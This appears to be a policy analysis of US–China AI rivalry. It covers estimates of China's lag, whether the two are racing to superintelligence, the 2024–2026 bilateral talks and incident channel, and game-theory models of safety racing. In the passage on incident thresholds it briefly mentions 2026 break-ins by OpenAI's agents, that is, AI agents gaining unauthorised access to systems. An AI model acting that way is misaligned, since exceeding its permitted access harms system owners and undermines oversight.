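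Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, which any competitor can then download. This would be strange for a developer that expected a decisive advantage from being the only one with the best model, but it makes sense for firms that are behind and want users. Publishing does cost them revenue. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

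The United States also spends much more on AI than China. Chatham House reports that large American technology companies invested over $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. The Bank of China has announced one trillion yuan for AI, which is less than half that amount, although the figure covers only one lender. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Export controls limit how much computing power China can buy, so its low spending is weaker evidence against a race than it would otherwise be.

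Orders for the H200 are more revealing. Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese firms had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own chips, which he thought were many years behind, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions ‘should involve humans’* (2026). If Beijing wanted above all to reach superintelligence first, it would probably take every good chip on offer. It seems to care more about not depending on an American supplier, at least for now. However, Bessent has an interest in playing down the sales, and some Chinese firms still want American hardware. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because it lost access to rented processors.

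### How far behind China is

Estimates of China's lag range from a few months to most of a year, and some sources express it as a difference in scores.

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026. He added that "every month counts". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the difference at about 3% in October. Most of the other figures come from research groups.

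| Estimate | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, June 2026, in Axios | 6–9 months | The two countries overall, in one adviser's judgement |
| Mozilla, September 2026, in Tom's Hardware | 3–6 months | Models with published weights and the frontier |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026, in Tom's Hardware | 6–7 months | Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months | The best models of each country on dozens of tests |
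| China Daily, October 2026 | About 3% | Performance of the top models |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | 47 points against 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 on a combined index |

A lag in months usually measures how long ago American models scored what the best Chinese models score today, while a percentage gap compares scores on the same day, so the two can differ widely and both be correct. If American models score 97 on an easy test and Chinese models score 94, the gap is about 3%, even if American models reached 94 seven months ago. Harder tests leave room for larger gaps. On the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, the best Chinese model scores 28% below the best American one.

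Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of models. Many Chinese models have published weights, but Mozilla's estimate covers such models from any country. The date matters too, because a single release can move the gap by months. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost matched Anthropic's most advanced model, according to El Financiero. By late autumn, after new American releases and tighter limits on rented chips, Tom's Hardware thought the gap might grow to nine months. All these figures exclude unreleased models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good ones.

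China trails the United States by much less in models than in chips. Imitation explains part of this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that in February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to collect its model's answers in millions of exchanges, then training on them. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on this method, called distillation. Firms that are behind can also reuse published ideas and efficiency gains that the leader has already proved. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that without these advantages China would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six to seven.

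This estimate weakens a common argument for racing, that China would keep its pace if the United States slowed down. If American firms held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese firms would have older models to learn from and might be delayed by about as long. ChinaTalk expects limits on American computing power or research methods to shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. So China's pace depends on America's, largely because Chinese firms learn from American models.

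### The dispute over superintelligence

The firmest denial of a race comes from the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. His 2026 chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", examines the belief that China is racing the United States to superintelligence in order to gain lasting dominance. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that this account is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes him as finding it plausible that AI could one day give a front-runner a lasting advantage, but he disputes that Beijing is already acting on that prospect.

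Rendall and colleagues agree that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They point out that neither country shows the secrecy and control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and that China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to get there first. They think some Americans who say otherwise probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they lobby and would profit from a policy of faster development.

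An interested party can still be right, but the more serious reply is that intentions can change faster than capabilities, and a government planning a sprint would have good reason to hide it. Rendall and colleagues allow for this by limiting their judgement to China's public actions. They also cite reporting from October 2025 that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence.

However, China would find it difficult to hide for long a secret project large enough to overtake the American firms. It has about a sixteenth of America's computing power, so it would have to gather a large share of its chips in a few places, and other developers would notice that they could no longer get any. Its leading firms would probably also stop publishing their best model weights and buy more foreign chips if they could. These signs would take time to appear, and an early research programme might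 produce none of them.

On present evidence, the United States and China compete in AI products, but only in chips do they respond to each other closely enough to count as racing. The American companies Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models, mainly because they are cheap, according to El Financiero. In a test where seven models each built an online coffee shop, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $48.99 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max cost $4.08, and most of the models produced a fully working site. This is ordinary commercial rivalry, and it would continue even without any interest in superintelligence.

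There is less evidence of a race to superintelligence. Some American officials and firms talk as if they were in one, and fear of China makes at least some of them less willing to slow down. The evidence doesn't show that Beijing is racing too. The race is therefore at most one-sided, and the United States isn't pursuing it consistently, since Washington still licenses chip sales to China.

### How a belief in a race can create one

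A false belief about a rival can become true if people act on it. American officials who think China is racing may reject safety rules and tighten export controls. Chinese officials may then conclude that the United States wants a lead large enough to dominate China, and speed up their own AI development. American officials would see their belief confirmed.

The game from the first section shows how little suspicion this takes. On its revised scores a state loses nothing by racing, so any suspicion of its rival is enough to make it race. Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2.5 instead of 3, because a state that hurries endangers itself too. Let *p* be the probability, in this state's estimation, that the rival will race. Treating the scores as amounts, which is an extra assumption, allows a simple calculation:

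expected score from racing = 2.5(1 − p) + 1p = 2.5 − 1.5p

expected score from holding back = 3(1 − p) + 0p = 3 − 3p

Racing is now the better choice only if *p* is above one third. A government that puts *p* at 20% holds back. If speeches and alarming articles raise its estimate to 40%, it races, even though its rival has done nothing new. The rival sees this and raises its own estimate.

Qian's account of Washington suggests that such estimates can rise without good evidence. She argues that people there often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and treat isolated examples as representative. Over the past year, evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones, yet commentators keep saying China is about to win. More accurate measurements of the gap may therefore do little to reduce alarm.

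Something similar happened with long-range missiles. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful, but the United States went on to build about a thousand, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up.

Chips are the nearest thing to this in AI so far. Triolo argues that American controls gave China a reason to develop its own hardware faster, and he reports that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who once supported tough competition with China, now more or less agrees. Nothing comparable has yet happened with superintelligence. Triolo thought in 2025 that officials in Beijing knew of the American belief in a decisive advantage but had probably not worked out what it implied. He warned that if either government came to think the contest had narrowed to one or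 two companies, both might direct their best chips to those companies, and neither would then want to discuss slowing down.

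## What rules the two powers share

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI on and off since 2023, and by early December 2026 they had agreed on a few things. None of these agreements limits how powerful a system anyone may build. They differ a good deal in form, and the Cold War provides a rough scale for comparing them.

| Level | What the two sides do | Cold War example |
|---|---|---|
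| Communication | Talk, or make sure they can reach each other in a crisis | The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow |
| Notification | Tell each other about defined events | The 1988 agreement to give notice of long-range missile launches |
| Common standards | Follow the same rules of conduct | The 1972 agreement on how warships behave near each other |
| Verified limits | Accept a cap that the other side can check | The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, with inspectors at missile sites |

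### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists American officials from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments. China sent people from five state bodies, including its science and industry ministries, and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, as China-US Focus (2024) noted.

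Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the talks went wrong when the Americans wanted to discuss runaway AI and the Chinese officials dismissed the subject as academic, then turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* instead blames the choice of delegates, since the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because China's science and industry ministries both sent people, although they may not have been engineers.

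These accounts of the failure are mostly American. From Beijing's perspective, the United States was already limiting China's AI by withholding chips, so a discussion of further limits may have looked like an extension of that policy.

Six months later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government reported this in its own account of the meeting, but neither signed an agreement. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

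The accord covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of their command and control. AI may still help to detect an attack, interpret the warning and draw up the options, and a president with a few minutes to decide would depend on all of these. The accord has no legal force, and neither country can see what software the other has installed in its nuclear command. Both sides probably gave up very little by agreeing to it, since neither had said it wanted a machine to make the decision.

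### The revival in May 2026

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks and found little interest. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. According to the Los Angeles Times, alarm about it in both capitals led officials to discuss an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May.

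Mythos explains Washington's change of mind better than Beijing's. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that in January Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had called for reviving the official dialogue, and that in February Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, had urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. Neither spoke for the government, but both are among the people it listens to.

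*Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reports that on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, described constructive exchanges between the presidents and an agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had made no formal announcement, although Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed the plan.

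### The September dialogue and incident channel

Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first round of talks in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. According to a White House fact sheet on the outcome, published on 25 September, the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", would hold the next exchange by November, and would set up a communication channel for incidents (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

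The Chinese version of the outcome is almost the same. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) also mentions a channel, a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a next meeting in November. But it calls the subject artificial intelligence, while the White House says both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The difference matters because most researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, and someone will eventually have to decide which systems the channel covers.

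A larger difference is the purpose of the dialogue. According to China's account of the September summit, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, which goes further than exchanging views. The governments also disagree about where wider rules should come from. Guo said China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

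The channel itself is the more practical half of the agreement, and the less finished. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would tell the other. Experts interviewed by VOA suggested quite different thresholds:

- Paul Triolo, who specialises in China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country.
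- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents during research from deliberate attacks. She said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

The threshold determines how often the two governments would use the channel. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would give both governments practice and a record of cases, but they would regularly have to tell a rival about embarrassing failures. Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A high threshold would avoid that problem, but officials who had never used the system might then have to exchange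 their first message during a crisis.

The arrangement is poorly suited to deliberate attacks. A government that had just used AI against the other would be unlikely to report it, so the two could use the channel only for questions and denials. Those could still help if the victim suspects the wrong country.

Some people on the Chinese side want firmer terms. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations and set out three aims in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two countries should agree on how to classify AI risks and what counts as a major one. They should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a country fails to report. They should also place AI within a broader exchange that gives China and other countries a full voice. The second aim would turn the channel into a real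 notification system, with penalties that go beyond anything in the American fact sheet. These aims are not an official position, though, and a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, criticises China's lack of a clear public agenda.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology, The Straits Times reported. This would still fall short of a common standard, because each country could go on testing as before. Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar writing in Caixin, argues that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If both governments agreed on those requirements, they would have their first shared rule on building frontier AI.

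A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On 19 November, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* still expected the details to emerge in the coming days.

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese press, gave 27 November as the date of the next round and described preparations both online and in person. Caixin also described the meeting as upcoming on 24 November. As of early December, it is safe to say only that the governments had agreed on the round and the channel and were preparing them. Neither report establishes that the round took place, that anyone staffs the channel or that either government has used it.

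UDN adds that the two countries made the preparations through their trade consultations, which Bessent and He also lead. In Geneva, the talks strayed from their subject when the Chinese delegation raised export controls. Now the same senior officials handle both tariffs and AI. This could help, since each side has something to offer the other, but a dispute over soybeans or chips could also interrupt the AI safety talks.

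### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing two different rules. The first is that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. The second is that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle with no human involved would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

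"Involved" is also a weak standard, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds would meet it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless someone defines which decisions humans must make.

VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks. In the Chinese news agency's account, which Rediff (2026) presents alongside Bessent's, Xi said that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". That account does not mention military decisions. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to TechRadar.

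The leaders put other principles in writing that day. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that they and Vladimir Putin issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to talk about reducing nuclear risks. They may have left the point on AI unwritten because they lacked time or wanted to avoid arguing over definitions. Without a written text, a future government could say that its predecessors had agreed to something else.

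Trump went further on 20 November and said that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. According to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not say what they would contain, when negotiations would start or how the rules would apply. A day earlier, he had rejected "globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit. The two statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but is willing to make a deal with Xi. The economist Cui Fan, quoted in Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its lead.

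For comparison, naval officers from the two countries met in Shanghai that same week under a 1998 maritime safety agreement. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), they reviewed how both sides had followed their written rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and chose topics for 2027. It was their second meeting of the year, after one in Hawaii in May. The rules are modest and have not ended dangerous encounters, but they come with a written text, scheduled meetings and people whose job is to raise complaints. The understanding on military AI has none of these yet. The maritime example also suggests that such rules take a long time to develop, since the maritime ones date from 2014, 16 years after the agreement they belong to.

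### The United Nations and other forums

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises evidence without prescribing policy, and its mandate excludes military AI. The Dialogue includes all member states but cannot bind them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the 2026 session, for which organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was building countries' capacity to use AI, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part at working level, through a senior adviser in the White House science office.

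Many governments therefore want something from the UN that has little to do with restraining frontier developers. This suits China's emphasis on helping developing countries and gives Washington another reason to limit its involvement. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. People disagree about whether it would compete with the UN process or complement it. Kratsios has rejected any "globalist scheme of control", so the United States is unlikely to accept such a body as a regulator.

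The United States and China both signed the declaration at the 2023 international AI summit at Bletchley Park, England, which recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. China signed the declaration at the 2025 Paris summit, but the United States refused. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. These declarations commit governments to principles and further cooperation but do not require them to stop or change anything specific.

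The two countries had been agreeing on less about military AI before Shenzhen. Both supported a call for responsible use at a conference in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed a more detailed document in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third conference, in Spain in February 2026, neither signed. The agreement Bessent reported nine months later is therefore a change of direction, if both governments understand it as he does.

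### Rules for the developers

Domestic laws can bind companies even when governments have made no commitments to each other. The strictest general law for frontier developers is the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025 it has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce large-scale risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine them for violations since August 2026. The same duties apply to OpenAI and Alibaba, so in a sense the EU has created a common standard for American and Chinese firms. But neither the US nor China agreed to it, the Act exempts military uses, and a company can avoid some of the burden by keeping a model out of Europe.

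China has required providers of public generative AI services to follow national rules since 2023. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. These rules give the state strong control over the firms, though much of their content concerns what a model may say. In the United States, California has required large frontier developers since January 2026 to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. A similar law in New York takes effect in January 2027. In September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

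The incident channel depends on such rules. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. A Treasury official cannot warn Beijing about an accident that a company has not reported. California's law partly meets this need, but the reports go to a state emergency office rather than to Washington. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try cooperation first and build trust while the federal government moved more slowly. A state can exchange information and set an example, but it cannot make a treaty or speak for the American military.

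### How much coordination there is

The table grades the bilateral commitments on the scale from the beginning of the section.

| Commitment | Form | Main gap | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Each government's account of the meeting | AI that informs the decision | Common standard, with no checks |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Each government's summary | No duty to act on what the other says | Communication |
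| Incident channel, September 2026 | Each government's summary | Thresholds, staff and response | Communication |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's spoken account | Which decisions, and how much involvement | Common standard at most, unwritten |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Trump's spoken announcement | All of the content | None yet |

Nobody outside either government can check compliance with any of these commitments. The two powers say they share principles for some military uses of AI, but they have no working system for telling each other about accidents. Principles are easier to agree on than such a system because they require no staff and reveal no secrets.

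Opinions differ on how far cooperation can go. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects a process of at least one to two years to produce several loosely connected arrangements, such as technical channels for evaluating models and narrow measures on cybersecurity and biological misuse. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship can support. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes any offer of restraint suspect.

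American officials are also cautious because Washington now thinks earlier agreements with China put American companies at a disadvantage. The Los Angeles Times cites the agreements that came out of China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity talks under Barack Obama. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, warns against repeating that experience. This is a good argument against promises that only one side would keep, but a much weaker one against an incident channel, because neither country gives up any capability by warning the other of an accident.

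Willis wrote in early March 2026 of a "near-total governance vacuum". That was too strong for governance as a whole, because European, Chinese and Californian rules already applied to frontier developers. It was nearly right about relations between the two powers, since the official talks had lapsed and only the nuclear statement and some general declarations remained. By December the governments had resumed talking and had at least agreed to warn each other of serious incidents.

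Premise 3, that the two countries have no shared rules for building or using the most powerful systems, is therefore only partly true. They now share one narrow rule about using AI with nuclear weapons, and perhaps a vaguer one about other military decisions. They still have no shared rules for building these systems. Neither government has promised the other to test a model before release, to keep it below a set level of capability, or to stop training it if something goes wrong.

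## How competition can make AI less safe

Competition can lower safety only if caution slows development. Rendall and colleagues think it does, since an AGI project is faster and easier to carry out if its developers ignore safety. Testing a model, fixing what the tests reveal and testing again can take months, and a rival may use those months to get ahead. Whether developers neglect safety as a result depends on what each expects to gain and lose, which is a question for game theory.

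### Three simple games

Suppose two powers, A and B, have each built a new system. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to test its system fully or rush it into use. In the tables below, 4 is the best outcome for a power and 1 is the worst, and A's score comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

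This is the game that advocates of racing to AGI have in mind. Both powers rush, and each gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both tested. Trust doesn't help, because a power that is certain its rival will test still does best by rushing. The powers need inspections that detect cheating early and a penalty large enough to make rushing alone worse than testing together.

| Stag hunt | B tests | B rushes |
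|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Here the best outcome for each power is that both test their AI systems, and each rushes only if it fears that the other will. They need evidence that the other side is really testing, which visits by each other's evaluators could provide, but they don't need penalties.

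| Chicken | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the AI version, both powers get their worst outcome if both rush ahead without safety testing, so each hopes the other will give way and can gain by looking reckless. Reassurance backfires, because a power will rush if it is convinced that its rival will always test. It helps to make backing down less damaging, for example through a reliable channel in a crisis or a deal that compensates whichever power gives way.

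The prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt differ only in how the powers rank two pairs of outcomes. A prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken if the powers come to fear a disaster from rushing together more than they fear falling behind. It becomes a stag hunt if they instead decide that rushing alone is worse than testing together, perhaps because a careless winner would also suffer the disaster. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore disagree about which game the powers are playing, and so about what would help. A treaty full of penalties could damage cooperation in a stag hunt, while an informal agreement would achieve nothing in a prisoner's dilemma.

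It is often hard to tell which game applies. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) associates capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, and brinkmanship with chicken. The paper also used a language model to match a catalogue of 1,612 AI risks to six standard games. The model found strategic interaction between several parties in 604 of the risks and matched each of these to about three games on average, partly because it had been asked to match generously. Still, calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma involves an assumption about the payoffs.

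### Why knowing more about a rival can be dangerous

The simple games allow only two choices, but *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal version 2016) lets each developer choose how careful to be. It models *n* teams, which could be firms or countries, competing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

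Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. When *µ* is large, this gain is small compared with differences in skill, so teams are less tempted to cut corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also takes an extra risk *ε* in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when

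*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

Now suppose that everyone knows every team's capability. The most capable team wins, but it must take enough risk to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. If its lead is Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the runner-up could win only by taking so much risk that it would rather lose. With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

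In between, each team may know its own capability but not its rivals'. The formulas in the report give these chances of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

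In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. But full information is sometimes safer than private information, where each team knows only its own strength. This is the case in the last row, where skill matters little and enmity is moderate.

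The United States and China are closest to the last column, since public tests show roughly how far apart their models are. On this account, the short lag between them raises the risk. So does strong enmity, and Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled ahead implies nearly the maximum level if taken literally.

But each team in the model makes only one choice, and can't watch the others, respond to them or make an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement requires. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human players, suggests that responses matter a good deal. Participants based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Players in an experiment risk much less than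 governments do, so the result is better evidence that people retaliate and try to catch up than of how often states would do so.

### Racing and pacing over time

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a contest between two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from speed 0 (a pause) to speed 1 (a race). Each firm can change speed at any time in response to the other. A firm's capability is the sum of its past development, and the capability frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities.

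A second line, the safety threshold, represents how much capability safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, so a firm that races will eventually overtake it. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any moment while the frontier is above the threshold, but not while it is below. The hazard, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, rises or stays the same as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing systems remain too powerful until the threshold catches up.

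Until a disaster happens, a firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. If two firms race, each firm's profit therefore grows at *α* − *β*. If they pace, both advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, each firm's profit grows at only *g*(*α* − *β*), but they run no risk.

The simplest case has a constant hazard *λ* everywhere above the threshold. Let both firms start exactly on it, and let *r* be the rate at which they discount future profits. As multiples of current profit, the two futures are worth

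pacing = 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing = 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). The discount rate cancels out. If *g* = 0.4 and *α* − *β* = 0.05, the hazard must be at least 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 3% per period. A firm that cared only about its profits would race at any lower hazard. If each period is a year, racing for a decade at a 3% hazard would carry a roughly 26% chance of disaster.

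Three per cent is also the hazard at which pacing becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing only its own plan. Racing remains an equilibrium up to a hazard of (1 − *g*)*α*. With *α* = 0.15 and *β* = 0.10, which keeps the difference at 0.05, this upper cutoff is 9%.

| Hazard per year | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Racing only |
| 3–9% | Racing or pacing |
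| Above 9% | Pacing only |

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. It gives up the same growth either way, but its rival's progress hurts it less only if the rival slows down too. At a hazard of 6% and a discount rate of 10%, pacing is worth 12.5 times current profit and racing about 9.1 times. In this stag hunt played out over time, both firms would be much better off pacing, but both will race if each expects the other to.

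The firms can sustain the better outcome with a threat. Both pace themselves as long as neither starts racing, and if one does, both race forever. In the middle range, the threat is credible because a firm whose rival is racing does best by racing too.

Delaying restraint can also destroy the incentive for it. Suppose the firms are level but already above the threshold. To return to safety, they must stop and wait for safety research to catch up, with no growth and continued exposure to the hazard in the meantime. With the numbers above, waiting is worthwhile only if it takes less than about five years. If it takes longer, the firms do better by continuing to race and accepting the risk.

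Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* doubles to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 1% and 3%, because firms give up less growth by pacing. Greater patience or a higher hazard can also help, and neither makes pacing harder to sustain. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, a racing equilibrium can persist even when safety research moves almost as fast as a racing firm.

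Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for firms and say only in a footnote that it might apply to the United States and China. Governments differ from these firms in two ways, with different effects. A government should care about the people a disaster kills, which makes pacing more attractive. It may also care mostly about its relative position. If *β* rises to 0.14 while *α* stays at 0.15, the lower cutoff falls from 3% to 0.6% but the upper one stays at 9%. Rivals focused on relative position gain less by advancing together, so they lose less by slowing down together, but each still loses as much by slowing down alone.

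It would also be hard to persuade American officials to accept the pacing plan, because they want a larger lead over China. When one firm leads, the follower races until it has caught up, while the leader may hold back and wait. Applied to states, this would mean the United States waiting while China caught up.

### What happens when capabilities are hidden

AI companies use their systems internally before releasing them. In an extension of the model that reflects this delay, a firm's progress becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed lag. A firm that breaks a pacing arrangement can then race for the whole lag before its rival finds out, and by then it has a lead that the rival can't erase.

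The worked example gives an idea of how long a lag the arrangement could survive:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 3% | None |
| 3.5% | About 1 year |
| 4% | About 2 years |
| 6% | About 7.5 years |
| 9% or more | Any |

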